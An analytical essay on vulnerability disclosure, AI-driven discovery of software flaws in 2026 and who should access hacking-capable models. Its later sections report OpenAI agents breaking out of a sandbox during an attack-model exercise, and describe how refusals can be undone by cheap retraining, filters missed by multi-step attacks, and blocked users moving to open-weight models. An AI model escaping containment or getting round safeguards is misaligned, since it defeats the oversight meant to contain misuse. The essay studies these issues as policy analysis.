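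Rescorla looked for signs that the supply of undiscovered flaws was shrinking. If it were, people should have found fewer flaws as a program aged. He took 1,391 usable flaws from a public database and worked out when each had entered the software. He saw no clear decline in any of the four programs he examined separately, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1. When he grouped the flaws by the year they entered the software, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline.

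Rescorla then made choices that favored disclosure. He used all the data, despite a bias that exaggerated the decline, and assumed that attackers would eventually find every flaw. Even then, it took around three years to find half the flaws (the paper gives both 2.5 and 3.5 years), so publishing at once would bring forward harm that might otherwise come years later. With future harm discounted at 3% a year, publishing was worthwhile only if discovery by attackers did at least 12% more damage than discovery by a researcher. Rescorla doubted that the difference was that large.

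That last doubt is questionable, because a careful spy may use a secret flaw rarely and against valuable targets, and can do a lot of damage before anyone notices. He thought heavy use of a flaw would soon alert somebody, and cited a claim that flaws usually leak within about a month.

Rescorla also acknowledged that his data were poor and that his conclusion covered routine flaws, not research into new kinds of flaw. He left out the pressure that publicity puts on companies because he knew of no good evidence for it. He assumed that people find flaws in random order. Thor Lancelot Simon, a programmer, objected on a mailing list that in his experience people tend to find the same bugs, and Rescorla (2004) agreed that the question was open and needed more study.

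### What happens after publication

Six years later, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) provided evidence about the pressure disclosure puts on companies. It combined records from CERT and from SecurityFocus, the company that hosted Bugtraq. It estimated that disclosure made a software maker that hadn't yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment. Makers also responded faster to severe flaws, and open-source projects were faster than companies that kept their code private.

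This result supports Schneier's claim that publicity makes companies act. It does not come from an experiment, so flaws that became public early may have differed from the others in ways that affected patching. It also covers only the release of patches, not their installation.

Pressure seems to work less well on the organisations that have to install the patch. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* reports an analysis by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute of 473 flaws that attackers had used. When somebody published exploit code before a patch existed, criminals got a head start and companies showed no more urgency about fixing the flaw. Because the analysis included only flaws that had been exploited, it can't show how often early publication was harmless.

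For *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (2013), researchers searched antivirus records from about 11 million computers for malicious files that had appeared before the flaws they exploited became public. They found 18 such flaws, and nobody had previously known about the early attacks on 11 of them. On average, attackers had been using a flaw for 312 days before it became public. Afterwards the number of attacks rose, in the most extreme case by a factor of about 100,000.

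Both sides can use these results. Attackers sometimes know about a flaw for most of a year while their victims don't, as advocates of disclosure say. But far more attackers exploit a flaw once it is public, as Rescorla assumed. Attackers had certainly found all 18 flaws, so the results can't be used to estimate how often attackers already have a flaw that a researcher has just discovered.

### Whether software gets safer

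If disclosure does lasting good, old code should have fewer and fewer flaws left. Ozment and Schechter (2006) tested this in *Milk or Wine* on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for checking their code carefully. They followed 15 versions over seven and a half years and worked out when each reported flaw had entered the code. They found that 62% of the flaws had been there since the first version in the study, as had 61% of the code in the latest version.

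They found strong statistical evidence that reports of those original flaws declined over time. The decline was slow, with original flaws having a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years. Each version also added code with new flaws, up to about one reported flaw for every 30,000 new or changed lines.

In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of the Firefox browser. Both became safer with time, although today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors.

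These studies count against Rescorla's bleakest possibility, an endless supply of flaws, at least for maintained software. Reports could also have fallen because people lost interest in looking, though that is less likely for OpenBSD and Firefox than for an abandoned program. But the decline was slow, close to Rescorla's best case, in which finding flaws helped only after years. Both projects are also unusually diligent, so a typical company's code may improve more slowly or not at all.

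### How often two people find the same flaw

The rediscovery rate is the share of known vulnerabilities that someone else finds independently within a given time. A high rate favours publishing, because someone else will probably find a flaw that is kept secret. Two studies from 2017 found very different rates.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study by Ablon and Bogart, examined a rare collection of 207 zero-day exploits, spanning 14 years, from a private group that develops them. In a typical year, about 5.7% of the underlying flaws that were still secret became public. Less than 1% became public within the first 90 days. On average, a flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years.

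Herr and colleagues studied 2,679 records of flaws in four widely used pieces of software, nearly all of them rated high or critical. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if two separate parties had reported it. The overall rediscovery rate was 12.7%. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for the phone system Android. OpenSSL, a library that encrypts web traffic, had a rate of 3.5%, but its records are unreliable. They list just one finder for Heartbleed, which two groups found within days of each other in 2014, after it had been in the code for years.

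Android had 287 serious flaws on record in 2016. Other people would have found about 17 of them at a rate of 6%, but about 63 at a rate of 21.9%.

Most of the difference comes from what the two teams counted. RAND measured how often a privately held flaw became public, while Herr and colleagues measured how often a second party reported a flaw before the maker had dealt with it. The flaws also differed. RAND's came from specialists who wanted exploits that would last, so these flaws were probably harder to find than typical ones. About 60% of them were in software whose code is private. Herr and colleagues studied flaws in open-source software that many people were searching, some of them for bounties.

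Timing is another difference. More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android took place within a month of the first report. This suggests that people often look in the same place at about the same time, perhaps because a new tool or another researcher's success drew them there. A flaw that has stayed secret for three years is well past the first month, when most of these rediscoveries happened.

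Neither team could measure how often an attacker finds a flaw and tells nobody, which is what matters most. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* criticizes RAND's study for this and for using a small collection of exploits that might not be typical. RAND had accurate dates for only about 61% of the exploits. Herr and colleagues' method stops counting once a patch is out, because people then have little reason to report the flaw again. But it may overcount in other cases, since some of the finders may not have been independent. Herr and colleagues first published higher rates, then lowered them after finding that some of Chrome's duplicate reports came from Google's own testing software or from one person reporting twice.

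The higher rates are probably the better guide for a researcher who has just found a flaw in popular software with ordinary tools. RAND's rate is more relevant to a flaw that an intelligence agency has chosen because it is hard to find. Herr and colleagues declined to apply their figures to the government's secret stock of flaws because outsiders know too little about it.

### When publishing pays

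In general terms, publishing pays when the chance that attackers have the flaw, times the protection gained, exceeds the harm from informing new attackers before users patch. Rescorla wrote this as an inequality:

p × (private damage + public damage) > public damage

Here p is the chance that attackers already have the flaw or will find it if the researcher keeps quiet. Private damage is what these attackers do while nobody else knows about the flaw, and public damage is what all attackers do after it becomes public. Public damage is on both sides because a flaw that attackers are using usually becomes public eventually, so silence only postpones the public damage.

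Whether a researcher should publish can depend on how quickly users install the fix, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a fix is ready. Attackers who had the flaw to themselves would do 100 units of damage, and once it was public, attackers would do 1 unit for each day the average user took to install the fix. If p is 12.7% and users take 10 days, the expected damage from silence is 12.7% of 110 units (100 plus 10), or about 14 on average. Publishing leads to 10 units, so it is the better choice. If users take 30 days, the expected damage is about 16.5 units with silence and 30 with publication, so the researcher should keep quiet.

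The first three values of p in the table come from the 2017 studies. They are stand-ins, because p concerns only attackers and those studies counted anyone who found a flaw.

| Chance that attackers have or find the flaw (p) | Publishing pays if the average user patches within |
|---|---|
| 5.7% | 6 days |
| 12.7% | 14 days |
| 21.9% | 28 days |
| 50% | 100 days |

The limits depend heavily on how dangerous the published flaw is. If somebody built a worm that did 10 units of damage a day instead of 1, each limit would shrink to a tenth, or about a day and a half at 12.7%. AI systems could shorten the limits by speeding up the writing of exploits, or lengthen them by making it more likely that several people find the same flaw.

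The calculation changes if no fix exists yet. Suppose the maker needs 90 days to write one. Publishing on the first day gives new attackers 90 extra days, which adds 90 units of damage. If the 100 units of private damage would build up evenly over a year, waiting 90 days does much less damage, about 25 units when attackers certainly have the flaw and about 3 when p is 12.7%. Publicity might make the maker two and a half times as fast, in line with Arora and colleagues' estimate, but new attackers would still have 36 days.

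On these numbers, coordinated disclosure is far better than full disclosure if the maker uses the time to fix the flaw. The main exception is a flaw that users can guard against without a patch, for example by switching off a feature they don't need. If the maker does nothing, attackers who already know about the flaw can keep using it, and the chance that others find it grows. A publication deadline limits this damage and gives the maker a reason to finish the fix in time.

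The comparison leaves out some benefits that Schneier values, such as better-informed customers and engineers who learn from old mistakes. These benefits are hard to measure and may take years to appear. They strengthen the case for publishing eventually, but they are a poor reason to publish before users can protect themselves.

### What publishing depends on

Publishing a flaw helps most when a fix exists. Some products, such as a chip used in millions of transport passes, can't be fixed and have to be replaced. Publishing may still be right, because buyers can then stop ordering the chip, but people who already have it stay exposed until it is replaced.

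Somebody also has to be responsible for the fix. A large software company has staff to receive reports and write patches, and it has a reputation to protect. A volunteer who maintains a free program in the evenings may want to help and still miss a 90-day deadline, especially if AI tools send in more reports than one person can read. As Herr and colleagues point out, OpenSSL supported as much as two-thirds of web traffic in 2014 on a very small budget. A deadline has no effect if the maker of an old camera has gone out of business.

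Finally, users have to install the fix, and many don't, as Code Red and WannaCry showed. A patch can even help attackers, because skilled ones can compare the old and new versions of a program and work out what changed. A maker that quietly fixes a flaw may therefore reveal it to attackers without warning the users who most need to update.

Rescorla recommended automatic patching in 2004 because it reduces the damage done after a flaw is published. Popular browsers now install fixes automatically, often within days of their release, but many home routers never receive them. A researcher could therefore be justified in publishing a browser flaw but not a similar flaw in a router.

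## Whether flaws can be fixed faster than they are exploited

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone reports it, the software's maker confirms it and writes a patch, and owners install the patch or replace machines that can't be patched. AI has greatly sped up discovery and can help write patches, but confirming flaws still takes a lot of human attention. Installation depends on the owners of millions of machines, and an attacker needs only one machine worth breaking into that still has the flaw.

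### The flood of new flaws

KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the CVE list of publicly known flaws grew by 100,222 entries between January and 13 November 2026, according to the security company VulnCheck. Another tracker listed 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI-assisted searches for flaws. Greig's *Google* (2026) reports that Google researchers found the monthly total rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August.

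The growth in these totals overstates the growth in danger. Part of it comes from the CVE programme letting more organisations issue numbers, according to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of such figures. Trend Micro's *Making sense of the vulnpocalypse* (2026) reports that the share of flaws rated critical has roughly halved, so the number of critical flaws has grown much less than the total. Many of the flaws had also been in the software for years before anyone counted them. If they are then fixed, a record number of discoveries could even mean that software is getting safer.

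The largest companies often fix flaws before attackers exploit them. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws on 13 October, after fixing nearly 1,000 in September, which was already about ten times the usual monthly number (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*). Attackers were already using only one of the October flaws. Microsoft credits language models for how many flaws were found. Oracle had fixed 1,449 flaws in its July update (Carrier Management, 2026).

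Microsoft's October figure shows that a rich company with control over its own code can fix a very large number of flaws. It doesn't show how long the company had known about them, or how many customers installed the fixes. Microsoft bundles the 1,400 patches, so customers don't have to install them separately, but a bigger bundle takes longer to test and is more likely to break something. Krebs reports that security experts have warned about the strain on corporate security teams. The count also gives those teams little help in deciding what is urgent, since some bugs are much easier to exploit than others, as *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little* (Wilson, 2026) argues.

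### Reports waiting for people

Repairs lag much further behind in open-source software, where volunteers often make them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found in open-source projects under Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its strongest hacking models. On 2 November the ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed. Another 4,866 had been reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), which puts the fix rate at about 4%.

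Patrick Garrity, who did VulnCheck's count, calls the record a "staggering failure". He calculates in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings to its total in the eight weeks to 2 November, while the number of fixes rose by 15.

The ledger probably understates the repairs. Garrity found 442 CVE entries that credit Anthropic, twice the number of fixes in the ledger, and he notes that Anthropic updates the ledger only in occasional batches. More than half of the ledger's entries appeared after early September, so some maintainers may have had little time to respond. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger also leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026)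 reports that Anthropic had confirmed patches for 629 of 5,087 flaws by 30 November, which is still only 12%. The number of flaws had hardly changed since the start of the month while the number of fixes had nearly tripled, which suggests either a burst of repairs or a backlog in the record-keeping.

Human checking is one cause of the delay. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (October 2026) reports that the company had found over 29,000 possible flaws, but its staff could review only about 6,000. Anthropic therefore launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends findings straight to maintainers who ask for them. This removes a queue at Anthropic, but the maintainers then have to check the findings themselves.

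Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a data transfer program that runs on a vast number of devices. He received 45 reports through Glasswing and had assessed 25 by early November. He rejected 19 of those as not being vulnerabilities and rated the other six as low severity. Anthropic says 94.2% of its findings are real. Curl's results don't refute that figure, because it is an average across hundreds of projects, and curl may have few serious flaws left to find after years of unusually careful attention. But each wrong report still takes up a maintainer's time, and a volunteer who has just rejected 19 may be slower to read the next.

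By November the ledger also listed more than 1,600 duplicates, up from 2 in early September. Garrity attributes the increase to the delay, because the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to report the same flaw. Some duplicates may just be two of Anthropic's own findings about one flaw, but if Garrity is even partly right, criminals running similar models could be finding the same flaws too.

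### How soon attackers arrive

Attackers use only a small fraction of all these flaws. In VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), Garrity counted 495 flaws that first became known to be exploited in the first half of the year, equal to about 1.4% of the number of flaws published in the same six months. This is not the chance that attackers will ever use a flaw published in 2026, because the 495 include old flaws and attackers may still start using some of the new ones. Zero Day Clock does not divide the two counts, because only the number of published flaws grew when more organisations could issue identifiers for them.

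The number of exploited flaws seems to have grown less than the total. If the percentage exploited had stayed stable, both would have doubled. Cisco's research unit Talos found that published flaws rose 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37% (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Google's researchers, who use a narrower definition, counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Flaws found with AI also don't obviously help attackers. VulnCheck traced 1,061 flaws to AI-assisted discovery and found evidence of attacks on 14 of them, or 1.3%.

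The evidence on whether attackers are getting faster is mixed. Among the exploited flaws VulnCheck recorded, the median time from publication to the first known attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. But the number exploited within a month of publication was around 200, about the same as in 2024 and 2025, and the share already under attack by the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%. A change in the mix of targets may explain part of the drop in the median, because a third of the exploited flaws, an unusually large share, were in content management systems, the software behind many websites.

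All these counts miss attacks that nobody noticed or that nobody could trace to a particular flaw. VulnCheck's also stop at the end of June, before the release of GPT-6 Astra and several other models with strong hacking skills. The counts are good evidence that AI had not caused a huge increase in attacks by the summer, but weak evidence about what will happen in 2027.

The median is 80 days, but 191 of VulnCheck's 495 flaws were under attack within a month of publication, and the fastest attacks come much sooner. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes attacks on OpenEMR, free software that an estimated 100,000 medical providers use for patient records. After VulnCheck published a batch of flaws in the software on 8 November, it put vulnerable copies online as decoys, and attackers reached them the next day. Over 23 days the decoys recorded more than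 1,000 attacks, all from 12 internet addresses. A few attackers can therefore put many clinics at risk before most of those clinics have read the warning.

Such speed has some precedent. In 2025, several groups targeted a widely used web component within hours of the announcement of a flaw in it, according to *2025 brought another record number of vulnerabilities*, by RIA, Estonia's state information system authority. AI may make such fast attacks normal, because it helps attackers work out from a patch what flaw it fixes. Kelli Vanderlee, an analyst at Google, told Greig that attackers may find it easier to use AI on published patches and announcements than to look for unknown flaws.

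### Getting patches onto machines

Organisations patch flaws much more slowly than the fastest attackers exploit them. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026 that Moody's, a credit-rating company, had found that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch. By that point, attackers had exploited more than half of the flaws in VulnCheck's sample. The American cybersecurity agency CISA now tells federal agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws within as little as three days.

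AI can help a security team decide which patches matter most and test whether they break anything. It can do much less about the other causes of delay. A hospital can't restart a monitor while a patient is attached to it, and a utility may have to wait for a planned shutdown before it can patch a control computer. Small clinics and water companies often have no security staff to read warnings about new flaws.

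Some machines never get a patch because the maker no longer supports them. Their owners have to replace them or isolate them from the network. Replacement can take longer than the maker plans for. Microsoft had meant to stop free updates for Windows 10 in October 2025, but extended them for a year after an outcry and later until October 2027. The extensions protect people who keep old computers, but also remove a reason to replace them.

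Of the 495 flaws VulnCheck recorded, 148 had been public for more than a year before the first known attack, and 55 of those for more than four years. Attackers can ignore the newest discoveries as long as so many old flaws remain open. Even a small rogue model that couldn't find new flaws could look up these old ones, and finding flaws faster won't help stop it unless defenders also install fixes faster.

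### Whether more searching helps attackers or defenders

The offence-defence balance describes whether a change in technology helps attackers or defenders more. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe's 2019 paper *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* examines how this balance shifts when both sides increase their efforts together. In one of its models, both sides search the same software for flaws, and extra effort helps attackers at first and defenders later.

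A simplified version shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, attackers and defenders each find the same share of them independently, and defenders fix every flaw they find. Attackers can use the flaws that they have found and defenders haven't. If each side finds 10% of the flaws, attackers find 10 and defenders fix one of those on average, which leaves 9. If each side finds half, attackers have about 25 usable flaws. If each side finds 90%, attackers find 90 but defenders fix about 81 of those, which again leaves 9.

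This depends on defenders fixing the flaws they find. The last column of the table covers the case where they fix only a tenth of them before attackers strike, which is close to the 12% of reported flaws that Anthropic had confirmed as patched by the end of November.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable by attackers if defenders fix all they find | Usable by attackers if defenders fix a tenth |
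|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 30% | 21 | 29 |
| 50% | 25 | 48 |
| 70% | 21 | 65 |
| 90% | 9 | 82 |

With so few fixes, more searching keeps helping attackers and never reaches the promised point where it starts to hurt them. In this model, it reaches that point only if defenders fix more than half of the flaws they find. (Attackers are left with p × (1 − fp) of the flaws, where p is the share each side finds and f is the share of their finds that defenders fix. This peaks at p = 1/(2f), which is below 100% only when f is above one half.) A flaw counts as fixed only once the owner has installed the patch.

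The model is crude because it treats all flaws as equally useful, although attackers have so far used only a small percentage of them, and because it assumes that attackers and defenders are equally good at finding flaws. Defenders may also fix the worst flaws first, in which case a low overall fix rate would make the danger look greater than it is.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the assumption that attackers and defenders are equal. They argue that tools for finding flaws have tended to help defenders, because developers can run them on their own code before releasing it. An attacker who later runs the same tool finds little. Flaws fixed before release also need no announcement or patch, so they avoid the slow stages that follow discovery.

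The 2026 figures fit parts of both theories. The number of exploited flaws rose, as Garfinkel and Dafoe would expect early on, but far less than the number discovered. Something other than AI could have caused a rise of that size. Talos expects discoveries to level off once AI has worked through the old code, which would suggest that the supply of flaws is running out. The growing number of duplicates may be an early sign of this. Running out of flaws to find would help defenders only if they had fixed the ones already found.

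Microsoft's experience supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, since it found and fixed more than 1,400 flaws in a month when attackers were known to be using just one of them. VulnCheck also thinks that, for now, access to advanced models is more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first. The argument works less well for volunteers who lack the staff and money to search for flaws before every release, and it doesn't apply to code already running in hospitals and home routers. Defenders have to fix that code with patches, which attackers can read to learn what the flaws are.

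The balance may therefore differ between kinds of software, and an average over all software would hide this. A browser that updates itself within days could soon become much harder to attack, while a camera that no longer gets updates becomes easier to attack every time AI models improve.

### Shorter deadlines for publication

Faster discovery has also strained the usual 90-day deadline for publication, which was based on the assumption that nobody else was likely to find the flaw in the meantime. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that rediscovery is becoming more common, but gives no rate to compare with the 2017 studies. Natalie Silvanovich of Google's Project Zero writes in *Policy and Disclosure* (2026) that a flaw reported today puts users at much higher immediate risk than one reported a year ago.

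Both groups changed their rules within days of each other in November 2026.

| | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | 90 days to fix, then usually 30 more before details | details after 90 days; 60 from February 2027; 30 from January 2028 |
| Anthropic, serious flaws | 90 days | 30 days from January 2027 |
| Anthropic, other flaws | 90 days | 45 days from January 2027 |

Project Zero's most interesting change is that it no longer withholds a flaw's details for an extra 30 days while users install the patch. Silvanovich argues that this delay has become worse than useless because it creates a false sense of secrecy. Attackers can now use AI to work out the flaw from the patch so quickly that it is reasonable, "though imperfect", to assume they need no time at all.

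Anthropic still plans to wait after a patch comes out, but for 30 days instead of 45. Silvanovich's argument is stronger for skilled attackers than for less skilled ones, since an explanation may still help people who can't do the analysis themselves. If capable models become cheap and widely available, more people will be able to do that analysis, and Anthropic's delay will protect fewer people.

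Project Zero had already made a smaller change in 2025, when it began announcing each report soon after sending it. The announcement gives the product, its maker and the date of the report, but no technical details. This tells other companies that build on the product to expect a fix.

Software makers raised sensible objections to shorter deadlines when Project Zero consulted them. A sudden change could expose users while companies were still improving how they fix flaws. Companies might also fix flaws that have a deadline before more serious ones that don't, or decide they can't meet the deadline and stop trying. Project Zero therefore phased in the change over more than a year.

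Whether a shorter deadline helps depends heavily on how many makers speed up to meet it, as the invented numbers used earlier to compare publication with silence illustrate. Suppose there is a 50% chance that attackers already have a flaw, that they would do 100 units of damage with it in a year, and that its maker used to take the full 90 days to fix it. If a 30-day deadline makes the maker finish in 30 days, it prevents about 8 units of expected damage. If the maker still takes 90 days, publication on day 30 lets anyone attack for 60 days, at 1 unit of damage a day, which raises expected damage by about 52 units. About 86% of makers would have to meet the new deadline for it to do more good than harm, and 73% would have to even if attackers certainly had every flaw.

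These percentages would fall if attackers worked faster in secret or if a warning without a patch helped users protect themselves. But they suggest that Project Zero was right to move gradually, and that Anthropic is taking more of a risk with open-source maintainers. As concessions, Anthropic tries to send a patch or workaround with each report, agrees a pace with maintainers before sending many reports, and will negotiate the timing for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure. The new deadlines also do not apply to findings that no person has reviewed.

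A disclosure deadline puts pressure on a software maker only if the finder keeps to it. By late July, according to VulnCheck, more than 150 of Anthropic's findings had passed their deadline without publication. In November, Anthropic acknowledged a backlog of overdue serious flaws and gave their maintainers another 30 days. Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* reports five exceptions in 12 years. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year. It has therefore stopped making publication depend on whether a flaw is fixed, because settling that could take several rounds of messages. Both Anthropic and Project Zero keep a separate seven-day deadline for flaws that attackers are already using.

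### Repair by AI and safer languages

AI can both find flaws and write patches for them. In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, the competing systems repaired 43 of the 54 planted flaws they found and produced patches for 11 of the 18 real ones. Those results are over a year old, and today's models would very likely do better.

Competition organisers can check each patch against a flaw they planted, but a maintainer has to make sure that a patch removes the whole flaw without breaking a feature that thousands of other programs rely on. According to *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* (Gooding, 2026), Anthropic's scanner sends maintainers proposed fixes along with its reports. The fix rate has been low so far even though Anthropic already tried to include patches with its reports, which suggests that reviewing and releasing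 patches accounts for more of the delay than writing them.

A product's owner could fix a flaw without waiting for the maker. In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, October 2025), Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron imagine organisations whose AI agents find and patch flaws in the software they run. This would help most with products whose makers are slow or out of business. But the patch might be wrong or might not work with the maker's next update, and it is unclear who would pay if it caused an accident. A wrong patch on a hospital's equipment could do more harm than the flaw. Switching off the affected feature until the maker responds is a more modest step, and some makers are already experimenting with it.

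Some flaws can be prevented by the choice of programming language. In older languages such as C, a programmer's mistake can let a program read or overwrite memory it shouldn't access. Memory-safe languages such as Rust automatically rule out most of these errors. Google began writing much of Android's new code in such languages, and the share of Android's vulnerabilities that involve memory errors fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024. Google did this without rewriting most of the old code, where memory errors become rarer as people find and fix them.

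That is one of the best measured improvements in software security, but it doesn't address every kind of flaw attackers use. The OpenEMR flaws included faulty access controls and mishandled database requests, which a programmer can write in any language. OpenEMR is written mainly in PHP, which already manages memory for the programmer. So are the WordPress plugins that account for many of the exploited flaws in content management systems. Owners of those systems will still depend on somebody finding the mistake, and will still have to install the fix before an attacker reads it.

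## Who should have access to AI systems that can hack

Someone can support publishing security flaws and still oppose giving everyone an AI model that can hack. Publishing a flaw reveals one weakness in one product, while releasing the model lets people find weaknesses in many products, including some that nobody has written yet.

A company can give outsiders different degrees of access to a model. It can publish the parameters for anyone to download. It can keep the parameters private and let people use the model over the internet, with stricter safeguards for the public than for approved users. It can also show outsiders only certain results, such as a list of suggested patches.

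### Whether the case for disclosure carries over

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2019), the AI governance researchers Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe noticed that AI researchers were borrowing ideas about openness from the debate over software flaws, and argued that the conclusions might not carry over to AI. Published research can help some people misuse a technology and help others guard against misuse. Which effect is larger depends partly on whether a good defence is possible and whether attackers would have discovered the same thing anyway.

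Publishing a software flaw often favours defenders because a patch can remove it. Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI research might be different, because its misuse can harm social systems, which are hard to patch. For example, no update can stop a population from believing forged videos.

Hacking is an awkward case for this argument because it harms digital systems, which Shevlane and Dafoe considered the easiest to patch. For that reason alone, it would be easier to justify releasing an open model that can hack than one that produces propaganda. But publishing flaws helps only if someone can write a fix and users install it, and in 2026 both steps fell far behind the discovery of flaws.

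A model's general ability to hack is also harder to remove than a software flaw. After a software maker patches one flaw, the model that found it can look for others. A developer can retrain or switch off a model on its own computers, but not copies that other people have downloaded.

The possibility of independent discovery gives some support to openness, because if rival companies will soon have equally capable models, keeping one secret only buys time. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other AI companies would have models like Claude Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards.

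### The case for wide access

When Hugging Face's staff began analysing July's attack, they sent their logs to leading commercial models. The logs were full of real attack commands, so the providers' filters blocked the requests. Hugging Face complained that such filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The staff ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own computers instead, and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. This also kept the credentials in the logs inside the company.

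In SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, Randolph Barr, head of security at Cequence Security, pointed out that the attacking agent had no restrictions, while the people investigating it did. The SANS Institute now advises security teams to test a capable open-weight model before they need one. Hugging Face hosts open models and so has a commercial interest in them, but that doesn't account for the blocked requests. GLM-5.2 was much less capable at hacking than the best closed models, so a defender in an emergency may need a model that will do the work more than one with the highest test scores.

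An AI company's safeguards can hinder even the defenders it has approved. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models completed requests for advanced security work, such as building a chain of exploits or getting past a login. The standard version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests, and the version OpenAI recommends to most approved defenders completed 2.0%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and reserves for advanced work, completed 95.0%.

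OpenAI chose requests that would also suit a criminal, so these figures don't mean that ordinary defenders fail at 98% of their work. But professional testers need this kind of help to find out whether a flaw is dangerous. Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security company SpecterOps, told OpenAI that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models hadn't managed in weeks of occasional effort. OpenAI published that endorsement to promote the model, so it is weak evidence of the typical benefit.

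Restricting access also concentrates power. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. A security firm without access may lose customers to a competitor that has it. Governments can also cut off access. According to Anthropic, the US government issued an export control directive to suspend all access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic has since released successors to both, but a hospital that had built its defences around either model would have had no say in the decision to suspend it.

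OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) accepts part of this objection. The company doesn't think it is practical or appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and wants to rely on objective criteria such as identity checks. This is fairer than favouring particular users, though OpenAI still writes the criteria.

### Teaching AI to attack for the sake of defence

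Security professionals have long attacked systems, with the owners' permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. Many of their tools are public. In 1995 Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, a free program that checked networks for known weaknesses, despite fears that criminals would use it. Metasploit, a collection of ready-made exploits first released in 2003, became a standard tool for professional testers, and criminals use it too.

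This history shows that public attack tools can help defenders, but it is an imperfect guide to AI. A collection of known exploits becomes less useful as owners install patches, whereas a capable model can look for new flaws. Attackers have also quickly adopted public tools for running AI agents. Anthropic reported in September that free software such as PentAGI lets anyone reproduce much of the machinery behind a state-sponsored AI hacking campaign the company had disclosed ten months earlier.

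In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that defenders can't predict automated attacks without building automated attackers of their own. They expect the usual safeguards to fail. Removing attack code from the training data leaves a model's general reasoning intact, and inexpensive further training can undo its refusals. Filters miss attacks made up of many harmless-looking steps, and access controls stop working once somebody leaks or publishes an equally capable model.

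Despite their paper's title, Zhuo and colleagues want to restrict access to attack models. They want developers to grade these models by ability, release them in stages, and run the dangerous ones only in closely monitored simulated networks. Developers would then use what the attack models learn to help train other models that can only detect and repair flaws, which they could release widely.

The proposal depends heavily on containment. Five months after the paper appeared, OpenAI's agents broke out of a sandbox during this kind of exercise. Their escape shows that an isolated test network is a much weaker safeguard than the proposal needs, though it doesn't refute the case for building attack models. Defensive and offensive skills may also be hard to separate, because a model that can find flaws in order to repair them can also do part of an attacker's work.

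### The case for restriction

A developer can't take back a model's parameters after publishing them, because copying a model costs almost nothing compared with training it. The Decoder quotes the AI Security Institute's warning that the growing hacking skills of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

Attackers can profit from a model that usually fails. If an attempt costs $2 and one in a thousand succeeds, each success costs $2,000, and the attacker still comes out ahead if the average victim loses $10,000 to them. A defender whose model misses only one flaw in a thousand, however, may still suffer a break-in through that flaw. Zhuo and colleagues argue that defenders need AI attackers because attempts are so cheap, but that is just as good a reason to keep the best models away from criminals.

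Safeguards seem to obstruct attackers. The malicious users whom Anthropic's Jacob Klein described moved to open-weight models when Claude's safeguards stopped them. Those models were several months behind the best, and the users would not have had to rely on them if Anthropic had published Claude's parameters.

Anthropic's September review of misuse, which covers December 2025 to August 2026, is also consistent with restrictions working. All the hacking cases involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, and none involved the stronger Fable or Mythos models. However, Anthropic can report only the misuse it detected.

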